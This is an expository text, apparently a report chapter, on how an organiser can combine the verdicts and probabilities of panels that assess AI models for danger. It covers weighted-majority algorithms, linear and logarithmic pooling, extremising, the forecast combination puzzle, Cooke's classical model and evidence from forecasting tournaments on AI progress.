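If the correct answer is revealed after every case, an organiser does not need to estimate the assessors' competence. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), every assessor starts with a weight of 1, and the organiser follows the side with more total weight. Whenever the panel is wrong, the organiser multiplies the weight of each assessor who was wrong by a fixed factor below 1, such as one half.

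Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives a short proof of what this achieves. Take 16 assessors, whose total weight starts at 16. Each time the panel errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total, so after *M* panel mistakes the total is at most $16\times(3/4)^M$. If the best assessor has made *b* mistakes, that assessor alone still has a weight of $(1/2)^b$, which cannot exceed the total. Solving for *M* gives

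$$M\le 2.41\,(b+\log_2 16)=2.41\,(b+4)$$

However many cases it judges, the panel makes at most 9 mistakes if its best assessor makes none, and at most 33 if its best assessor makes 10. For *n* assessors, $\log_2 n$ replaces the 4 in the bound, so doubling the number of assessors raises the bound by only two or three mistakes.

The proof does not assume that assessors are independent, that their competence is steady, or that cases arise in any particular way. The bound holds even if 15 of the 16 assessors copy each other, or if an adversary chooses the cases. But it only limits the panel's mistakes relative to those of its best member. If the best assessor errs on 20 of 100 cases, the bound allows 57 panel mistakes, which is worse than tossing a coin. Log-odds weights can make a panel better than any of its members, but only when the assumptions behind those weights hold.

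Choosing an assessor at random, with probability proportional to weight, improves the worst-case limit on mistakes. If an assessor's weight is halved after each mistake, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*b* + 2 ln *n*, where *n* is the number of assessors and *b* is the number of mistakes the best one makes. With 16 assessors, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limit is 19.4. However, a regulator might find it hard to defend a safety decision made by random draw.

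The best assessor may also change as AI models change. An assessor whose weight has been halved 20 times has about a millionth of its original weight and can hardly regain influence. To address this, Littlestone and Warmuth stop cutting a weight once it falls below a set share of the total. With halving and a floor of 1/160 of the total, their bound limits the weighted vote of 16 assessors to about 26 mistakes for each period with a different best assessor, plus 3.1 for each mistake that assessor makes in the period.

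*Online Mixture of Experts*, a 2025 extension, aims to match the best weighted panel instead of the best single assessor. Before each case, the algorithm raises each estimated competence by a margin that shrinks as the record grows, then computes the best weights for these raised estimates. The total accuracy lost while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the average loss per case shrinks towards zero. With five language models answering yes-or-no questions, the learned weights reached 73.5% accuracy, the same as the best possible weights, while a standard learning algorithm reached 69.4%. The analysis assumes independent assessors, and computing the weights becomes impractical for large panels.

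Both algorithms need the correct answer after each case, which an oversight panel may not get. If developers shelve every model that triggers an alert, the organiser finds out about misses but never about false alarms. Under Littlestone and Warmuth's rule, which cuts weights only after a panel mistake, only assessors who said "no alert" would ever lose weight. An assessor who always said "alert" would end up with the most influence. To prevent this, the organiser could investigate some shelved models, or mix test questions with known answers into the panel's ordinary work.

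## Combining probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how sure the assessor is. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 55% and someone who puts it at 99% both say "alert", and if they are equally competent, their verdicts carry the same weight. But 55% means odds of 1.2 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Suppose three assessors with separate evidence put the probability at 99%, 45% and 45%. The majority says "no alert", but if danger and safety were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds of danger are 99 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 66 to 1.

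A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how sure the assessor is in that case. The weights in earlier sections can't recover this, because they are based on competence, which is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose an assessor is 55% sure in half of all cases and 99% sure in the other half, and is right that often in each half. Their competence is 77%. Two such assessors with independent errors are also right 77% of the time if they only vote, since a coin toss has to settle their disagreements. If they report probabilities and the panel follows whichever assessor is more confident, it is right 88% of the time.

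The gain depends on *calibration*, which means that events an assessor rates at 60% happen about 60% of the time. If an assessor is right in only 80% of the cases they rate at 99%, their 99% should count as 80%.

### Two ways to average

A *pool* is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities, and for a yes-or-no question the *logarithmic pool* is a weighted average of their log-odds:

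$$p_{\text{lin}}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,\qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

In both the linear and logarithmic pools, the weights sum to one. Suppose three assessors with equal weights report probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. The linear pool averages these to give 2.25/3 = 0.75. The logarithmic pool averages their log-odds, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.94, to give 1.40, which converts back to a probability of 0.80. The table shows what happens if the third assessor changes their report.

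| Reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.95 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.999 | 77% | 94% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.01 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0 | 43% | 0% |

Moving from 0.95 to 0.999 multiplies the third assessor's odds by more than 50, yet the linear pool hardly changes. The logarithmic pool responds much more, but it lets any assessor veto the others by reporting a probability of zero. A report of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so the pool is zero too, unless another assessor reports 1, in which case the pool is undefined.

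Real forecasters often give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. In *Probability aggregation in time-series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) analysed forecasts on 166 political questions, each of which had at least one forecast of 0 and one of 1. They replaced these with 0.01 and 0.99, and found that the exact replacement values made little difference. But each question had at least 212 forecasters, and the choice can matter more in a small panel. If three experts give 0, 0.6 and 0.7, replacing the 0 with 0.02 gives a logarithmic pool of 29%, while replacing it with 0.001 gives 13%.

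### Later evidence and finer questions

Suppose the assessors who reported 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 all learn that the model has passed a test that safe models are 20 times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. Each assessor should divide their odds of danger by 20. If they do this and then pool linearly, the pooled probability of danger is 22%. If the organiser pools linearly first and then divides the pooled odds by 20, it is 13%. The logarithmic pool gives 17% in either order, a property that statisticians call *external Bayesianity*.

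Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without this property, someone can influence the result by choosing when to disclose evidence. In this example, a developer with a favourable test result would do better to hold it back until the panel had pooled its opinions.

For a yes-or-no question, shared evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so a weighted average of the log-odds rises by that amount if the weights sum to one. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives the same condition for questions with any number of answers.

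The linear pool has its own advantage, which is that dividing an outcome into subcategories does not change its total pooled probability. Suppose a model must be either safe, dangerous because it helps with cyberattacks, or dangerous because it helps with biological weapons. One assessor gives these outcomes probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives 50%, 10% and 40%. Both put the total probability of danger at 50%, and so the linear pool is also 50%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives 56%, 22% and 22%, so the pooled probability of danger is 44%, lower than either assessor's. If the organiser had asked only whether the model was dangerous, the logarithmic pool would have given 50%.

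Dietrich and List describe the general result, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools make the pooled probability of each event depend solely on the assessors' probabilities for that event and also preserve any opinion they all share. With a linear pool, nobody can change the pooled probability of danger by splitting danger into categories. The logarithmic pool lacks this protection, so an organiser who uses it should fix the categories in advance.

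No formula has both advantages unless it follows one assessor. Genest and Zidek surveyed the many competing formulas in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), they objected to judging pools by such tests, because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. This objection is fair if coherence is wanted only for its own sake, but an oversight panel has a practical reason to care about the order of updating if a developer controls the evidence.

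### Shared and separate evidence

The weighted vote derived earlier also adds log-odds, but it gives each assessor's log-odds a weight of one instead of averaging them. In effect, it treats an "alert" from an assessor with competence 0.8 as a report of 80%. For the reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, this gives odds of 1.5 × 2.33 × 19 = 66.5 to 1, or 98.5%, compared with 80% for the logarithmic pool. When the pool uses equal weights, the two methods differ only in how confident the result is. They always fall on the same side of one half, because dividing the total log-odds by the number of assessors can't change its sign.

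The right choice depends on whether the assessors saw the same evidence. If three assessors have studied the same evidence and all say 90%, their agreement is no reason to go higher. If each has different evidence, and danger and safety were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool (which they call "geometric") for shared evidence, and a "multiplicative" pool with full weights for separate evidence. Using full weights on shared evidence can badly understate the danger. In the earlier example, the three assessors should have divided the odds of danger by 20 after the new test, but full weights would count the test three times and divide the odds by 8,000.

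Full weights also need a correction for the base rate π. Each assessor has already taken the base rate into account, so a plain sum would count it once per assessor. The remedy is to add up only how far each assessor has moved away from it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and three assessors with separate evidence each say 30%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds of danger by 3.86, so together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 6.4:1, a probability of 86%. Both averaging pools would give 30%, and full weights without the correction would give 7%.

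Many panels fall somewhere in between. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The combined probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Full weights would give 4/5, which is too high even for different flips, because both flips are evidence about the same hidden bias.

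### Extremising

When assessors hold partly separate evidence, an organiser can pool their probabilities and then *extremise* the result, which means moving it away from one half. The usual formula multiplies the log-odds by a factor *a* greater than one:

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

If three assessors give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95%, their equally weighted logarithmic pool is 80%. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 2 raises this to 94%. Multiplying them by 3 raises it to 98.5%, the same result as giving each assessor a weight of 1 instead of 1/3.

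*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious. One cause is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 95%, an assessor can overestimate by at most five points but underestimate by much more. For example, suppose three assessors have log-odds that are two too low, exactly right and two too high. They would report 72%, 95% and 99%, which average 89%. The median and the logarithmic pool both give 95%.

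The other cause affects all three methods. People who know they lack relevant information sensibly stay closer to 50%. But the group may have much of the information each member lacks, so its combined forecast should be more confident than a typical member's. If everyone has shrunk their log-odds to a fraction *c* of what the full evidence supports, the right factor is *a* = 1/*c*.

Baron and colleagues studied how much correction real forecasts need, using the first year of a forecasting study in which 1,973 people estimated the probabilities of international events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise. They then found the factor that minimised the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0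 if not).

| Group and method | Best factor *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Consistent with this explanation, medians need less correction than means, and forecasts from people who think they know more need less than those from people who think they know little. But the reported gains are probably overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor on the same questions they used to score it. They also left out one question they considered misleading, where the average forecast was on the wrong side of one half and extremising would have made it worse.

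Tests on new questions also favour extremising, but with smaller gains. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula with one adjustable parameter that beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. The study of 166 questions and 2,365 forecasters repeatedly fitted each method on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. A weighted average of probabilities, smoothed over time, had a Brier score of 0.102. Averaging log-odds with learned correction factors reduced this to 0.090, and a fuller model of how opinion changed over time reached 0.082. On questions that stayed open for one to two months, however, the log-odds method barely improved on the plain average, scoring 0.120 against 0.123.

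### When extremising does harm

Extremising is a mistake if assessors share their evidence or are already overconfident. Baron and colleagues later found sets of forecasts for which the best factor was below one, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, for an average similar to the logarithmic pool, a small push away from one half is more likely to help than to hurt. That is a reason to start with a modest factor when there is no track record.

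Results with AI forecasters also vary. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averaged several forecasts from a language model system, had another AI agent resolve disagreements between them, and then applied a statistical correction, Platt scaling. This last step let the system match "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of its averaged AI forecasts by a fixed 1.73, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Repeated runs of one model may share most of their evidence, so the main reason to extremise them would be that the model hedges too much. An organiser can check for hedging with test questions, and shouldn't borrow a factor from a different set of forecasters.

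The usual formula can push a probability in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) considers a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so extremising should raise the average further above the base rate, but the usual formula lowers it because it moves probabilities away from one half. For an AI panel with a 10% base rate and a pooled probability of 30%, extremising by a factor of 2 gives 16% if the probability is moved away from one half and 62% if it is moved away from the base rate.

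### From a probability to an alert

The cost comparison behind the vote threshold also applies to a pooled probability *p*. If $C_m$ is again the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, the panel should raise an alert when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is about 0.1%. Unlike the vote threshold, the limit doesn't depend on the base rate, which the assessors have already included in their probabilities.

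When the limit is this low, the choice of pool can determine whether an alert is raised. Suppose one of nine assessors puts the probability of danger at 2% and the other eight put it at 0.01%. The linear pool gives 0.23%, which is above the 0.1% limit, but the logarithmic pool gives only 0.018%. Any one assessor can trigger an alert under the linear pool by reporting 1%, even if all the others report zero, and can block one under the logarithmic pool by reporting zero. Before relying on either pool, the organiser should find out whether the dissenting assessor knows something that the others don't.

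Extremising is also riskier here than in a forecasting tournament. If the pooled probability is 2%, extremising by a factor of 2.5 lowers it to 1 in 17,000, and the panel raises no alert. Extremising away from a 10% base rate instead gives about 1 in 620, which is still high enough for an alert. If the assessors all relied on the same test, the organiser should not have extremised the 2% at all.

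A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good decisions at such limits. Baron and colleagues justify the score by assuming that the probabilities at which people would act are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But a regulator's limit may be close to zero, where the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true probability of danger is 1%, reporting 0.01% instead worsens the expected score only from 0.0099 to 0.0100, but it prevents an alert at the 0.1% limit. Rounding can cause the opposite error. If the organiser replaces every zero with 0.01, as in the study of 166 questions, neither pool can fall below 1%, and the panel will raise an alert about every model.

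## Performance weights against equal weights: the evidence

In principle, a panel should give its better assessors more weight, whether it counts votes or pools probabilities. But the organiser can only estimate their skill, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the weights improve it. Economists have long experience of this trade-off, because many of them forecast the same figures, such as growth and unemployment, and the true figures come out within months.

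### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, combined forecasts of economic growth between 1959 and 1999. Each forecast used a different predictor, such as an interest rate, with up to 73 predictors per country. The combinations often beat a benchmark that used only past growth. The most accurate ones, such as the plain average, took little or no account of how well each predictor had done recently. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*: weights that are optimal in theory often do worse than equal weights (*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, 2017).

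The puzzle appears in more than one data set. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In one study it covers, researchers tried various weighting schemes on forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment, and few of the schemes did better than the simple average. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

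### How estimation error uses up the gain

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the first has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2+1.5\,(1-w)^2$$

The variance is smallest at *w* = 0.6, where it equals 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect knowledge of both forecasters' skill would lower the variance by only 4%.

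An organiser who estimates the weight from past errors will be off from the best value, 0.6, by some amount *d*, which adds 2.5*d*² to the variance. Equal weights are off by 0.1, so estimated weights are better only if they are typically off by less than that. If errors follow a normal distribution, this takes about 23 past forecasts from each forecaster. The table also shows a pair of forecasters whose skill differs more.

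| Error variances | Best weights | Equal weights | Weights from 10 past forecasts | Weights from 100 past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

When two forecasters have variances of 1 and 4, ten past forecasts are enough to capture most of the gain from performance weights. Equal weights are a poor choice for this pair, since the better forecaster alone would have a lower variance, 1.

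Correlated errors make the weights harder to estimate. If the two error variances are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and the correlation is *r*, the best weight for the first forecaster is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_2^2-r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

For variances of 1 and 1.5, a correlation of 0.7 gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.82. A correlation of 0.9 gives the first a weight of 1.35 and the second −0.35. Ten past forecasts are too few to distinguish reliably between those two correlations, so the organiser might give the second forecaster a negative weight when it should be positive.

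Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of estimation error. They show that a plain average can beat estimated weights whenever the best weights are close to equal, and they support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. Claeskens and colleagues (2016), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that the usual proof that certain weights are optimal treats them as fixed numbers, although estimated weights vary with the data. When the weights are estimated, the combination can be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat the plain average.

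Estimation error may not be the only cause. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that economies change, so weights that fitted the past may not suit the future. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the puzzle to how the methods are compared. The usual statistical tests have little power to detect a real difference between two combination methods, and when a test finds no difference, researchers tend to favour the simpler method. Frazier and colleagues argue that estimating the forecasts and weights more efficiently can remove the problem. If they are right, some of the evidence for equal weights shows only that the gain from weighting was too small to detect, though that is still a reason for an organiser not to spend much on measuring skill.

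### Cooke's classical model

Economic forecasters often have decades of data, but a panel on an unfamiliar risk may have none. Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* for such panels around 1990. Assessors answer test questions from their own field, and researchers have used the method for problems such as estimating how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The assessors estimate quantities rather than give yes-or-no verdicts, so a panel on AI risk might estimate what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a new model will complete.

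1. For each question, every assessor gives three figures. They think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
2. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. The organiser counts how many true answers fall in each. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated assessor should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1.
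3. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated assessor would, by chance, get counts at least as far from the expected ones.
4. The *information score* measures how narrow the assessor's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible answers.
5. The assessor's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
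6. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the assessors' probability distributions, which is a linear pool. The organiser tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pooled forecasts score best on the test questions.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the two scores. For *q* test questions, let $s_j$ be the share of true answers in range *j* and $p_j$ the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The calibration score is

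$$C=P\!\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2q\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for comparing observed counts with expected ones. If range *j* covers a fraction $d_j$ of all plausible answers, the information score for one question is $\sum_j p_j\ln(p_j/d_j)$. The organiser averages this over the questions.

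Suppose three assessors answer 20 test questions about percentages. Each gives ranges of the same width every time, centred on 50 for simplicity.

| Assessor | 5% and 95% figures | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 80 | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 50% |
| B | 45 and 55 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 2% |
| C | 35 and 65 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 48% |

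Assessor B is overconfident, with ranges that contain only 12 of the 20 true answers when they should contain 18. B's ranges are nearly eight times as informative as A's, but B's calibration score is about 1/160 of A's, so B has almost no weight. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that the model excludes any assessor whose performance is below the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove B. C is less well calibrated than A but gets nearly as much weight because C's ranges are narrower.

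The calibration score depends heavily on the number of test questions. If B had answered only ten questions, with 2, 3, 3 and 2 true answers in the four ranges, the proportions would be the same but the calibration score would be 0.10. B would then pass the cut-off and could receive a large share of the weight, because B's ranges are the most informative.

### Testing Cooke's weights on new questions

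The first results strongly favoured Cooke's performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that Cooke and Goossens compared three methods on 45 panels: performance weights, equal weights, and using only the top-scoring expert. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 panels and came first overall in 27. But Cooke and Goossens tested the methods on the same questions that had been used to set the weights, and scored them by the same product of calibration and information. Both choices favour performance weights.

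Robert Clemen pressed the first objection in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He left out one test question at a time, set the weights from the others, and scored the panel on the question he had left out. Performance weights beat equal weights on nine of the 14 panels he analysed. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win on at least nine of 14 panels 21% of the time, so Clemen's result is no evidence of an advantage. It isn't strong evidence against one either, because performance weights needed 11 wins for statistical significance, and a method that truly wins on 70% of panels would reach 11 only about 36% of the time.

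Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question improves the record of any assessor who got it wrong, which gives that assessor more weight when the panel answers it. In a simplified example, two assessors each answer nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, with A missing the first and B the second. When the organiser leaves out the first question, A has a perfect record on the other nine and B has one mistake, so the panel follows A on the first question and gets it wrong. When the organiser leaves out the second question, the panel follows B and is wrong again. The weighted panel scores eight out of ten, although either assessor alone would have scored nine.

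Later tests reduced this bias by holding back several questions at once. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covered 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Colson and Cooke set the weights from 80% of each panel's test questions, scored the panel on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights on 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better on 32 panels, so Clemen was right that the earlier comparisons exaggerated their advantage.

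On the new questions, the weighted forecasts had only 75–80% of the calibration score of the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. An equal-weight pool includes everyone's disagreements, so it tends to have very wide ranges, which often contain the truth but may be of little use. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by an extreme outcome might still reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

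In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) studied single best estimates, which do not depend on Cooke's scores, using data from 530 experts and 580 test questions. The median of the equally weighted pool was 46% better than a plain average of the experts' medians, and the median of the performance-weighted pool was 65% better. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, which requires no performance weights.

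They also tested whether the experts differed in skill by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members. If the differences were due to luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They looked so different that luck alone would produce such a result less than once in a million times. This is good evidence that skill varies within panels, although Cooke is an author of both validation studies, and the 2017 paper still measures success by his own combined score.

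### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments can measure skill on far more questions than an expert panel can. The international forecasts that Baron and colleagues extremised came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. After each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. If their success had been luck, they should have fallen back to the average the following year.

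In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of about 0.65 from one year to the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. With that correlation, someone two standard deviations above average in one year should be about 1.3 above in the next. Some of the superforecasters' lasting advantage may have come from working in teams with other good forecasters, so the advantage doesn't measure individual skill alone.

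Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested weighting in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. A plain average of individual forecasts was less accurate than a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of skill weights from that of the other two steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from the same project's results that weighting by track record can substantially improve accuracy.

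A cruder method is to rank people by past accuracy and average the top few equally. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) tested this in simulations and 90 existing data sets. Averaging everyone works badly when skill varies widely, and following the single best person works badly when the ranking is unreliable or when averaging would have cancelled out errors. A group of about five top performers did well across nearly all these conditions. The organiser only has to identify who belongs near the top, without estimating a precise weight for each person.

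In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus held in summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional human forecasters, a gap well within the range of chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Averaging in hundreds of weaker bots reduced accuracy far more than any cancelling of errors improved it.

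Accuracy alone can be a poor guide for selecting forecasters, because an accurate forecaster who agrees with everyone else does not improve the group's average. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) measured each person's *contribution*, which is how much worse the group's average would have scored without them. They dropped everyone with a negative contribution and weighted the rest by the size of their contributions. On nearly 200 current events with 1,233 forecasters, this beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. It also worked on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

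Suppose an event happens after three forecasters gave it probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. Removing the third forecaster would raise the squared error to 0.16, while removing one of the other two would lower it to 0.0625. The third forecaster therefore made the average more accurate and the others made it less accurate, although all three thought the event more likely than not. A reckless forecaster would also look good on any single question where a bold guess happened to be right, so the method averages each forecaster's contributions over many questions.

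### Forecasts of AI progress and risk

People who disagree about the danger of AI often disagree about events decades away, so an organiser might hope to give more weight to whichever side has predicted recent events better. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a test of this idea. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

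The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament in which 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking the median therefore improved accuracy far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

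The groups did differ on AI. Both underestimated its progress, but superforecasters did so by more.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

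If these four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they may provide little more evidence than one outcome, which would favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Weights could not have corrected the shared error, because no weighted average of 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% can exceed 8.6%.

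The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were also all close to zero. This limits how much weighting can change the combined estimate, even if the weights measure skill perfectly. If the weights average 1, the weighted average differs from the plain average by the covariance between weights and forecasts, so weighting hardly moves the result when the more accurate forecasters hold much the same range of views as the less accurate ones.

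The 38 questions were a weak test of who can foresee large changes. A simple rule of predicting no change did better than individual forecasters, largely because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who understood rapid change well would have had few chances to show it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reported a similar result from a survey about AI. It scored 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI. Those who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The median forecast was nearly exact for two of five benchmarks, including the FrontierMath mathematics test, where it was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion,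 and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Skill at forecasting test scores may therefore not extend to forecasting AI's effects on the world, which are closer to what an oversight panel needs to judge.

Events since then have counted against the more sceptical forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with outcomes and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Todd himself forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score reached 94% by September. He chose which forecasts to review, so his comparison is less systematic than the tournament's, but it suggests that a strong record in forecasting geopolitics did not guarantee accuracy about AI.

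The two groups' views have meanwhile converged. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and has twice asked them to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' mean rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The superforecasters now give an earlier date than the experts (2028 against 2030) for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

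Experts and superforecasters also largely agree about harm. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports. Any weighted average of the two medians for a major harm would fall between 62% and 70%.

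The most important forecasts, those about long-term AI questions, can't be scored yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending track-record weights to these questions an open problem. It recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would show who forecasts near-term AI progress best, but the Persuasion Tournament's results are a reason to be cautious about using that ranking to weight forecasts of events in 2050.

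### When weights have helped

Performance weights have helped most where skill differed widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, and performance weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models. A wide gap in skill is also easier to detect. On 20 yes-or-no test questions, the less competent of two assessors will outscore the other about 18% of the time if their competences are 0.7 and 0.8, and less than 1% of the time if they are 0.6 and 0.9.

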